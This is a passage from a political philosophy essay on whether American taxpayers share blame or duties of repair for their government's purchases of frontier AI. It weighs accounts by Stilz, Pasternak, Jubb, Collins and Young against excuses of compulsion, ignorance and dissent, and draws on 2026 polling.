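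If a Swiss assembly debated and approved an order for ChatGPT, its voters would have authored the purchase, though they would not necessarily be to blame for it. The GSA's officials negotiated their agreement without such a debate, and that kind of discretion counts against saying that American voters authored it.

### Hobden on blaming the citizenry

Christine Hobden argues in *Citizenship in a Globalised World* (2021) that democratic citizens are collectively morally responsible for what their state does at home and abroad. As the political theorist Shuk Ying Chan describes the account, every citizen belongs equally to the responsible group, but the burden of putting things right varies with capacity, influence and benefit. As members of the group, citizens can be blamed, asked to apologise and, where it is justified, collectively punished.

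If the purchases wronged the farmer in Malawi, she could therefore blame the American people. The nurse would belong to that people as much as a technology investor who dines with senators, but the investor would have to do much more to put things right.

Stilz (2023), in *Are citizens responsible for global wrongs?*, finds it difficult to make sense of a whole citizenry being culpable. She thinks it is better to ask what each person culpably contributed to the wrong. The OpenAI agreement shows the appeal of this approach. Before blaming a driver, we ask what she knew and what she could have done instead. Neither question has a single answer for Americans as a body, because most had never heard of the agreement, while some presumably welcomed it and others disliked it. Stilz's approach therefore raises the same questions Beerbohm would ask the nurse about her vote and her silence.

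Chan doubts that people whom the state has marginalised belong equally to the group that is to blame. She suggests that they may have a responsibility to each other, as people who suffer the same oppression, to correct injustice. This idea fits segregation better than it fits a risk that everyone shares.

In a reply to her critics, Hobden stresses that she wants to change how people think about citizenship, and that her account can guide them even where the right action isn't obvious. Thinking about citizenship in this way could make the nurse more attentive to what her government buys, but that doesn't show that she is to blame for what it has already bought. Stilz's doubt seems better founded than Hobden's position.

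### Fair play

If citizens aren't culpable, there may be too few culpable people to answer for all of the state's wrongdoing. Collins and Lawford-Smith, in *Responsibility for States' Actions*, call this a "culpability gap" and list several reasons why citizens who aren't guilty might still have to help fill it, including that they benefit from the state.

The simplest version rests on fairness. Suppose the households on a private road take turns clearing the snow. One man never helps but drives to work on the cleared road every morning. *Fairness, Benefits, and Voluntary Acceptance* (Song 2023) discusses the principle of fairness, under which he does wrong by enjoying the benefits of others' cooperation without contributing.

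The man may say that he never asked for a clear road. Philosophers disagree about whether people must accept a benefit before they owe anything for it. In *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, Klosko points out that the state's most important benefits are public goods, such as national defence, which people receive whether or not they accept them. So it isn't clear what would count as refusing them, or whether someone who says she doesn't want them is free of the obligation.

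Fair play can also explain why citizens should help pay for the state's wrongs. If a state's debts lapsed whenever the government changed, nobody would lend it money or trust its treaties. Compensation is therefore part of the cost of having a state, and a citizen owes her share of it for the same reason she owes her share of the cost of the courts.

On this account, citizens have task-responsibility, without blame, because they benefit from living under a working state. If buying frontier AI left the United States with a debt, the nurse would owe her share however she felt about her citizenship. The gangster whom Pasternak's account did not cover would also owe his share, since he relies on the police to protect his family.

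But the nurse owes this duty to other taxpayers, who would pay more if she paid nothing. The farmer in Malawi has her claim against the United States. Fair play governs how Americans should treat one another once they have a bill, but it can't establish that buying AI created one.

#### When the benefit comes from a wrong

Pasternak argued in 2017 that citizens have no duty to share the cost of goods that their state produces by wronging people, for example through an unjust immigration policy that makes its own population better off. She thinks they should instead give up the benefit to compensate the victims, and that this could even justify breaking the law if it stood in the way.

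In *Fair Play Externalism and the Obligation to Relinquish*, Frigault (2024) imagines a thief who leaves stolen goods on a stranger's doorstep, wrapped as anonymous gifts. The stranger has done nothing wrong but should give the goods up on learning that they were stolen. Frigault thinks the stranger may have this duty even if the victim has died without heirs, because the theft still taints the stranger's claim to the goods.

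Jubb thinks such cases show less about benefit than they seem to. Someone who buys stolen goods has to return them even if the thief overcharged him so badly that he gained nothing. Perhaps the buyer's mistake was to treat the thief as someone with a right to sell.

Barry and Wiens, in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, accept that innocent beneficiaries can owe the victims something, but only if receiving and keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm. A veteran who got a quick reply last year because a federal office used ChatGPT doesn't prolong any harm by keeping the letter. An investor who keeps her shares in a lab because racing makes them more valuable is a more plausible case, especially if she votes against slowing down.

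### Who gains, and whether the danger cancels the gain

OpenAI's investors and employees gain from government purchases if the sales are profitable. People who deal with federal agencies gain if the software makes the agencies faster or more accurate. Taxpayers gain if the software saves more than it costs. Some of the taxpayers' gain may come from the race between AI labs, since labs competing for customers have a reason to offer governments discounts.

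The nurse shares in these gains, but she could also die in a catastrophe. To see whether she still gains overall, suppose the models save the government a net $300 million a year, or $2 for each of 150 million taxpayers. Suppose also that a year's purchases cause 100 expected deaths, spread evenly over the world's 8 billion people. Each person then faces an extra one-in-80-million risk of death. If avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $10 to her, this risk costs her about 12 cents.

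On these invented figures, the nurse is $1.88 better off. The farmer bears the same risk but doesn't get the $2, so she is 12 cents worse off, if we value her safety as highly as the nurse's. Equal exposure to the danger therefore reduces the nurse's benefit only slightly.

If the purchases were 20 times as dangerous, the risk would cost each of them $2.50. The nurse would be 50 cents worse off overall, so it would be strange to hold her liable as a beneficiary. The farmer would have a much stronger complaint than before, but the nurse would no longer owe her anything on this ground.

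On this account, the duty disappears as the danger grows, which is backwards for a theory of responsibility for risk. Ignoring the danger and counting only what the nurse gained would avoid this problem, but it would also make a man who fell ill after eating a free meal a beneficiary of the cook's negligence.

Accounts based on benefit are better at identifying people who gained a great deal. An investor who made $1 million from a lab's growth still has a large net gain after subtracting $2.50. These accounts also limit what anyone owes, because people who only have to give up a wrongful gain can't owe more than they gained. In the first example, the nurse could owe at most $2 as a beneficiary, even if the government's total debt ran to billions.

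None of this makes her culpable. If the race adds close to the 71 percentage points of risk in Gan's scenario, hardly anyone benefits from it on balance, so benefit can't explain why anyone should help prevent it.

### Residents who rely on the political order

Jubb rejects accounts that tie citizens to their state through benefit or endorsement, because they treat the state like a club that people join for some purpose. He argues that a state provides the order that lets people with conflicting purposes live together. He holds people responsible for what the state does when they help maintain that order, and notes that, strictly speaking, this applies to legal residents rather than citizens.

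An American who moved to Lisbon 20 years ago no longer structures her life around the US political order. Jubb's account would leave her out, though she may still vote in federal elections. It would include a Canadian who works on the same ward as the nurse, even though he can't vote.

To explain what taking part means, Jubb borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who reluctantly accepts a job at a weapons laboratory. George's presence may even slow the work down, because he is less zealous than the person who would have replaced him. But he shapes his work to fit the laboratory's goals, so he is a participant. Jubb contrasts him with two invented characters:

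- Georgina studies how diseases spread, and weapons makers happen to find her results useful. She may help them more than George does, but she isn't part of their project.
- Geoff is a convict whom the military drags from his cell to test its weapons on. The project uses him, and he doesn't take part in it.

The nurse is more like George than Georgina or Geoff. She fills in her tax return according to the state's rules, relies on its courts and plans her life assuming the state will continue. An academic whose published research OpenAI happens to use is more like Georgina.

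Jubb's account supports task-responsibility, not blame. It covers open purchases such as the GSA agreement, but not wrongs that officials hide from the public. In the 1980s Shirley Porter, the leader of Westminster City Council in London, secretly used the council's housing to move likely Conservative voters into marginal wards. The scheme cost the council more than £40 million, and the courts held Porter and her associates personally liable. Jubb denies that British citizens in general were responsible for it. It is harder to say whether the account also excludes the hidden clauses in the Pentagon's AI contracts, because the public knew about the contracts but not the clauses.

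Unlike Stilz, Jubb thinks citizens can share responsibility for what their state does even if it isn't a democracy. He thinks Germans under the Nazis shared responsibility for repairing at least some of the regime's wrongs because the regime depended on broad public acceptance. North Koreans, in his view, don't share this kind of responsibility because their state rules by such complete coercion. If China's government rests mainly on public acceptance, Chinese residents could share responsibility for its payments to Chinese labs. Jubb admits he hasn't worked out exactly how much acceptance is enough, and acceptance is hard to measure where people can't safely say what they think.

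### Collins on who should pay

A state may have several of these reasons for charging citizens at once. In *Distributing States' Duties* (2016), Collins proposes that the state divide the cost according to the reasons it has a duty, then charge the people to whom each reason applies.

Her example is a group of five teenagers who do odd jobs. They are carrying a bookcase on the stairs when Tim, who is chatting, stumbles, and the bookcase breaks a child's foot. All five should help lift it off, since anyone who can lift should do so. But if the duty to pay the medical bill comes only from wrongdoing, and only Tim was careless, Tim should pay it. Dawn, who was careful throughout, can fairly ask why she should contribute.

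Americans who protested against the invasion of Iraq could ask the same question about helping Iraqis. If the duty to help came only from wrongdoing, Collins would place the burden on the people who were wrongly involved. If it came from the country's ability to help, the protesters would have to contribute because they are able to.

Suppose the United States owes $100 million for AI safety work because of its purchases. Half of the duty comes from officials' wrongdoing, 30 per cent from the country's capacity to help and 20 per cent from benefit. If the careless officials can pay only $10 million, Collins would divide the remaining $90 million between capacity and benefit in the same 3:2 ratio.

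| Reason for the duty | Who pays | First division | After the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing | Careless officials | $50 million | $10 million |
| Capacity | Taxpayers, according to their means | $30 million | $54 million |
| Benefit | People who gained from the purchases | $20 million | $36 million |

The taxpayers' share averages 36 cents each. But the state may pass on the shortfall only if capacity and benefit alone justify the full charge. Otherwise, the victims, or in this case the safety work, get less.

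Collins admits that nobody can weigh these reasons so precisely. She suggests targeted taxes as an approximation, such as petrol taxes for a state's duties on global warming. A levy on the labs' computing power could serve the same purpose for AI.

It may also be hard to find anyone who did wrong. In 1979 an Air New Zealand plane crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing 257 people. Poor organisation caused the crash, and no individual seemed to be at fault. Collins replies that organisations become careless because people ignore warnings, believe implausible excuses and fail to check one another's work. If an agency bought a model without considering the danger, somebody probably failed to ask about it.

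Her proposal can require the nurse to help pay for safety work without treating her as a co-author or an accessory. But the nurse's share would depend little on the purchase, since Americans could afford to pay for that work even if their government had never bought a frontier model.

### Changing a harmful process

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wrote about injustice that nobody in particular intends, would give the purchase even less weight. Frigault illustrates this kind of injustice with an experiment on buses in Queensland, Australia. Volunteers boarded with empty fare cards and asked to ride anyway. In more than 1,500 trials, drivers let white volunteers stay on 72 per cent of the time and Black volunteers 36 per cent of the time. The researchers attributed this to snap judgements about who seemed trustworthy, not to racial hostility. Drivers of all races favoured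 white passengers, so replacing a few drivers wouldn't solve the problem.

Young holds that people who take part in the processes that produce such injustice share a responsibility to change them. This responsibility is forward-looking and implies no blame. What each person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise with others.

This kind of division of labour suits prevention. If a man robs somebody in the street, he alone should compensate the victim. But it would be absurd to leave preventing future robberies entirely to convicted robbers, since everyone has a part in making the streets safer.

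The AI race is not an obvious example of structural injustice, however. Young describes processes that threaten some groups with domination or deprivation while giving others more opportunities, but an AI catastrophe could kill the investor along with the farmer. The two are still unequal, since the investor profits from the race and can influence it, while the farmer can do neither. That inequality may be enough to make the race a structural injustice, but someone who thinks only the danger matters will find Young's framework a poor fit.

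If it does fit, the nurse takes part in the race in several ways. She may pay for ChatGPT, her pension fund may own shares in the companies that build AI, and she votes for people who could regulate them. Her taxes also connect her to the race, though probably weakly. She could do more through her union than alone, and a pension trustee or a senator could do more still.

All of them would need to change the conditions that make labs race, and this would be nearly as urgent even if the government cancelled every AI contract.

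## Which taxpayers are excused

The nurse in Ohio is one of about 150 million people who pay federal income tax. One of her colleagues may have voted for the president to help America win the AI race, and another may be a foreigner who can't vote. All three help pay for the same contracts, but an excuse that works for one may not work for the others.

Taxpayers need an excuse only if their government's purchase has contributed to a wrongful AI race. If it has, they can say that they had to pay, that they didn't know, or that they opposed it.

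### Compulsion

When a family pays a ransom, the kidnappers may use it to buy a faster boat for their next kidnapping. The money helps them as much as it would if the family had given it willingly. The threat excuses the family, but a payment made under threat can still be a contribution.

If the kidnappers had instead emptied the family's bank account themselves, the family's money would have paid for the boat, but the family would have done nothing. Paying tax is usually more like paying the ransom. Jubb points out that he intends to pay his taxes when he sends back his self-assessment form, though he never consented to them. A patient who agrees to an operation under anaesthetic consents to it but takes no part in it. So taxpayers' lack of consent doesn't show that they aren't taking part.

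Most British employees never file a tax return, because their employers deduct the tax from their wages. For them, paying tax is more like having money taken than handing it over. But it would be odd if a self-employed plumber shared responsibility for a purchase and his salaried neighbour did not, merely because the plumber files a return. The accounts of citizens' responsibility avoid this result because they also rely on factors other than payment, such as voting or living under the state's protection.

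Compulsion works best as a defence against blame. Its strength depends on how serious the threat is and how much harm the person does by giving in. The nurse has a very good excuse, because she could go to prison for evading tax and her few cents do almost no harm. The same threat wouldn't excuse her for planting a bomb.

The excuse covers only what the law forces people to do, so it can't cover the nurse's vote or her silence. It is also weak for people who would have paid willingly. A man who would happily have paid twice as much for the Pentagon's AI programme can't claim that he paid only because he feared prison.

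Compulsion is a much weaker defence against task-responsibility. States raise most of the money they owe through compulsory taxes, so if compulsion excused taxpayers from contributing, hardly any state could pay for its wrongs. On Jubb's account, compulsion exempts citizens only if the state rules mainly by force. He thinks even the Nazi regime didn't rule that way, though resisting it was very dangerous. It seldom needed force against most of the population and couldn't even remove crucifixes from schools. If he is right, the threat of a tax penalty doesn't come close to exempting an American.

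### Ignorance

Suppose a landlord's boiler leaks gas and makes his tenant ill. If nobody had serviced it for six years, "I didn't know it was leaking" is a bad excuse, because he should have had it checked. If an engineer inspected it last month and missed a tiny crack, the landlord couldn't have known, so he isn't to blame. He might still owe the tenant her medical costs, because unavoidable ignorance removes blame but not necessarily task-responsibility.

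#### What the public could have found out

Anyone who followed the news could have known that the Pentagon was working with frontier labs. Albon (2025) reported the four awards of July 2025 at the time in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.

It was harder to find out what the Pentagon was paying. The Pentagon made the four awards through "other transaction agreements", which generally fall outside the federal government's normal purchasing rules. These agreements can attract companies that don't usually sell to the government, but they risk reducing accountability and transparency, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

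Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the agreements are also exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending website. A separate database used to let anyone look up contracts anonymously, but the government has replaced its public website with one that requires an account. Opening an account is easy, but it is hard to know what to search for. The Cyber Command contract, for example, was worth $3.5 million, more than the Pentagon had initially obligated under OpenAI's much better-known deal of June 2025, yet the only discussion of it that Poulson could find was a LinkedIn post by a company that analyses government purchasing. Even a careful search could mislead people, because a security researcher had planted two fake payments to OpenAI in the official records to expose a flaw.

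Taxpayers can't be at fault for not knowing the terms of the contracts, which were the hardest to discover. The Intercept had to sue the government under the Freedom of Information Act to get more than 400 pages of documents, many of them heavily redacted. It published them in September 2026, 14 months after the labs signed the original deals. By then it was still waiting for some of the other labs' contracts for classified networks, and the government's lawyer had given it conflicting answers about which version of OpenAI's contract was final.

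Civilian purchases are easier to trace than military ones. GAO's auditors chose most of their civilian examples from lists that agencies publish online, but for the military they had to consult a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. Even so, an agency can acquire AI without meaning to. The GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the seller added a chatbot the agency hadn't asked for.

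#### When people should have known

People are at fault for not knowing something only if they could have found it out and had a reason to look. The GSA announced its deal with OpenAI publicly, but the nurse had no more reason to read that announcement than to read thousands of others about federal purchases.

Many people know little about AI in general. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 American adults how much they felt they knew about it (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Nineteen per cent said "hardly anything"; the share was 25 per cent among people without a four-year college degree and 9 per cent among people with one.

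Other taxpayers know less about AI than they think. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of 5,154 adults surveyed said they understood the basics of how AI works. Asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents got 48 per cent right on average, slightly worse than if they had guessed at random. The sample wasn't random, so the figures may not hold for the whole country. People who wrongly believe they understand something have less reason to look it up, so it is harder to blame them for not knowing it.

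Ignorance is also a weak excuse if knowing would have changed nothing. Suppose the nurse's brother says he would have objected to the Pentagon's contracts if he had known the terms. If he then reads them in The Intercept and still doesn't object, ignorance wasn't the reason for his silence.

#### Secrecy as more than an excuse

On Stilz's account, citizens owe the same whether the state acted openly or in secret. Jubb excuses citizens from responsibility for some secret wrongs, which he compares to a burglary. When he leaves his flat for work, he makes it possible for a burglar to steal his stereo, but he doesn't take part in the burglary. Officials who secretly misuse public money take advantage of taxpayers in a similar way.

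Citizens can share responsibility for a public policy even when they are excused for what officials secretly did under it. Jubb thinks British people were responsible for the general shape of housing policy in the 1980s, but not for Shirley Porter's secret scheme to move voters around Westminster. By the same reasoning, Americans would share responsibility for the public policy of paying labs to develop military AI, but not for a secret clause that departed from it.

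It can be hard to tell whether a secret act departs from public policy or carries it out. In the early 1980s, a group with links to the Spanish government kidnapped and killed suspected members of ETA, the Basque separatist organisation. Jubb leaves open whether Spaniards in general were responsible, because it is unclear who knew what and how far the killings were part of a wider campaign against Basque separatists. The hidden clauses in the Pentagon's contracts are also a borderline case. Few people would have guessed the details, but they should not greatly surprise anyone who knew that the labs were building military prototypes.

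### Dissent

Dissent requires action, such as voting, writing, marching or refusing. It is the best defence against the charge of being an accessory, because it shows that the citizen did not stand by, but it is a weak defence against task-responsibility on Stilz's account, under which opponents of a policy owe as much as its supporters.

But saying no isn't always enough. Jubb imagines telling a secret to a well-known gossip and forbidding them to repeat it. When the secret gets out, people can fairly blame him for telling it. Similarly, a voter who helps elect a candidate knowing that he wants to speed up AI development can't clear herself just by saying she never approved of that part of his programme.

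People may also oppose something connected with AI without opposing the race. Quinnipiac found in March that 65 per cent of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their community. Asked about three possible reasons, 72 per cent of these opponents chose electricity costs. Campaigning for cheaper electricity does not excuse someone accused of ignoring the danger of catastrophe.

#### What Americans tell pollsters

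Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In September 2026, 64 per cent of 2,140 adults said that AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8 per cent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In July, 63 per cent of the 1,559 adult citizens surveyed by YouGov (2026) thought that AI was advancing too quickly.

How many people seem to fear a catastrophe depends on the question:

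- Seventy-three per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second survey, published in September.
- Sixty-three per cent said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, in a Politico poll that Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes.
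- Twenty-seven per cent of 3,008 registered voters said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, as Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported in June.

The polls differed in date, sample and wording, but a person can give all three answers without contradicting herself, because she can worry about something she thinks possible but unlikely.

Wording matters even more when slowing down has a drawback. In December 2025, about 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development of AI to manage risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). But people in the Politico poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. In the September poll that Labow describes, slightly less than half of adults thought it was extremely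 or very important for the government to prioritise competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Support for safety rules looks firmer. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters chose mandatory safety and security standards whenever they had the option. The institute campaigns on AI policy, so it had an interest in this result, but the result is consistent with Quinnipiac's.

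Public opinion on military AI depends on how it is used. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 36 per cent supported the military using AI to select military targets and 51 per cent opposed it. People were almost evenly divided on surveillance for security purposes, with 45 per cent in favour and 44 per cent against. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that, in a poll for a technology think tank, 79 per cent said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

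There is less evidence about the government's everyday use of AI. In a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, 24 per cent expected AI to have a positive impact on the effectiveness of government services over the next ten years, and 31 per cent expected a negative one (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). None of these results directly measures whether Americans want their government to buy from frontier labs. Someone could think AI is developing too fast and still want a veterans' office to use ChatGPT.

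#### Whether a poll can show consent

Consent is an act that gives someone else permission, so a poll can't show that the public has given or refused it, even if everyone answers honestly. A patient consents to an operation when she signs the surgeon's form, even if she dreads it, but not when she tells her sister that surgery sounds like a good idea.

Polls are also weak evidence about the conditions that matter to Stilz, Pasternak and Jubb. A citizen who thinks the president is handling AI badly may still live in a democratic legal state, want to belong to it and accept its right to rule. In September, only 31 per cent of adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, but that is no evidence that the other 69 per cent rejected their citizenship.

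What people owe should not change as quickly as their opinions can. Annenberg's researchers questioned most of the same people again in June and July, and found that opposition to new data centres in their area had risen from 49 to 61 per cent in about four months. If what people owed depended on their opinion of a policy, many of them would owe a different amount in July than in March.

Polls are strong evidence against any official's claim that the public demanded a faster race. They also show that many people can't plead ignorance of the danger, even if they knew nothing about the contracts. A quarter of the voters in Jain's poll thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't name AI as one of their two most important issues. This could be a sign of neglect, though a voter who can't afford her insulin has good reason to put health care and prices first.

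### Six people

Besides the nurse, who has never heard of the contracts, consider these taxpayers:

- A retired engineer in Dayton votes for candidates who want America to win the AI race.
- A librarian in Columbus has spent a year campaigning against the government's contracts with the labs.
- A Canadian works on the same ward as the nurse. He pays US tax but can't vote in the United States.
- A delivery driver is an American citizen whom the police have beaten several times. No court will hear his complaints.
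- A bus driver in Leeds pays tax to the British government, which, let us suppose, buys OpenAI's models to answer letters.

The table's Beerbohm column concerns complicity, and the other three concern task-responsibility. Where a result may be surprising, the cell gives the premise that determines it.

| Person | Beerbohm: an accessory? | Stilz: owes a share? | Pasternak: owes a share? | Jubb: owes a share? |
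|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse | Only for what she should have found out | Yes | Yes, because she need only intend to support the state | Yes for open purchases, but not for secret wrongs |
| Librarian | Perhaps slightly, because she still supports the state's institutions | Yes, because the state protects her rights too | Yes, unless she rejects her membership | Yes |
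| Canadian | No, because he has no vote to misuse | Doubtful, because the state protects his rights but gives him no vote | Not as a citizen, but perhaps as a resident | Yes, because he relies on the state's political order |
| Delivery driver | Depends on what he could safely have done | No, because the state doesn't secure his basic rights | Yes, if he still wants to belong | Unclear, because most people accept the state but it uses force against him |
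| Bus driver | Only for British purchases | Only for British purchases | Only for British purchases | Only for British purchases |

Lawford-Smith would say that nobody in the six cases is complicit, because none of them affected what the government bought. This conclusion is most surprising for the engineer, who wants the race to happen.

All the accounts in the table connect the engineer to the purchase, but he isn't to blame if he has considered the evidence and honestly believes that an American lead would make everyone safer. If he thinks the race could easily kill millions and supports it out of national pride, he is to blame for supporting it. He can't plead compulsion, since he would have paid willingly.

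The nurse isn't to blame for never having heard of the contracts, but she is slightly at fault if she was already worried about the race and didn't ask what her government was doing. On Stilz's or Pasternak's account, her ignorance doesn't reduce what she owes.

The librarian has the best defence against blame, since she opposed the contracts as much as anyone could reasonably ask. Yet on Pasternak's account she may be a clearer case of an intentional citizen than a neighbour who ignores politics, because people who regard the government as an alien power seldom try to persuade it. Her case depends on how she feels about belonging to the state, and she may feel strongly that it is hers.

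**The Canadian** could have written to a member of Congress, but he wasn't neglecting a democratic role by staying quiet, because he isn't a citizen. His position under Stilz's account is less clear. Jubb points out that a state can tax non-citizens and protect their basic rights, and Stilz passes on the state's debts because of that protection. But she also requires that people have a vote. If lacking one helps to exempt Black Americans under segregation, it should count for something here too, although the Canadian can vote in his own country and nobody treats him as an inferior. Pasternak would not charge him as an intentional citizen, but he might still have to pay if the wrong came from a reasonable attempt to protect everyone who lives in the country, because she would then charge all residents.

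On Stilz's account, a single beating might not exempt **the delivery driver** if a court punished the officer, because the state would still be securing his rights. His claim is much stronger because the courts won't hear him. Pasternak's account could be harsher on him. If the driver loves his country and wants it to treat him better, he may count as an intentional citizen and owe a share, while a neighbour who has given up on the state owes nothing. Jubb's test applies to whole states, so it doesn't settle the case of one man whom a widely accepted state treats brutally. The driver is the least likely of the six to be at fault for keeping quiet, because protest could bring him another beating.

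The British bus driver isn't responsible for the US government's contracts, even if he admires them, because he isn't a member of the state that signed them. But he can't avoid responsibility for a British purchase from OpenAI by pointing out that the lab is American, because his connection to his government's order would be the same if the lab were based in Leeds. He has a better excuse than an American for the lack of limits on the lab, since he can't vote for the US politicians who regulate it. That excuse doesn't cover the order itself, which British officials could have refused to place.
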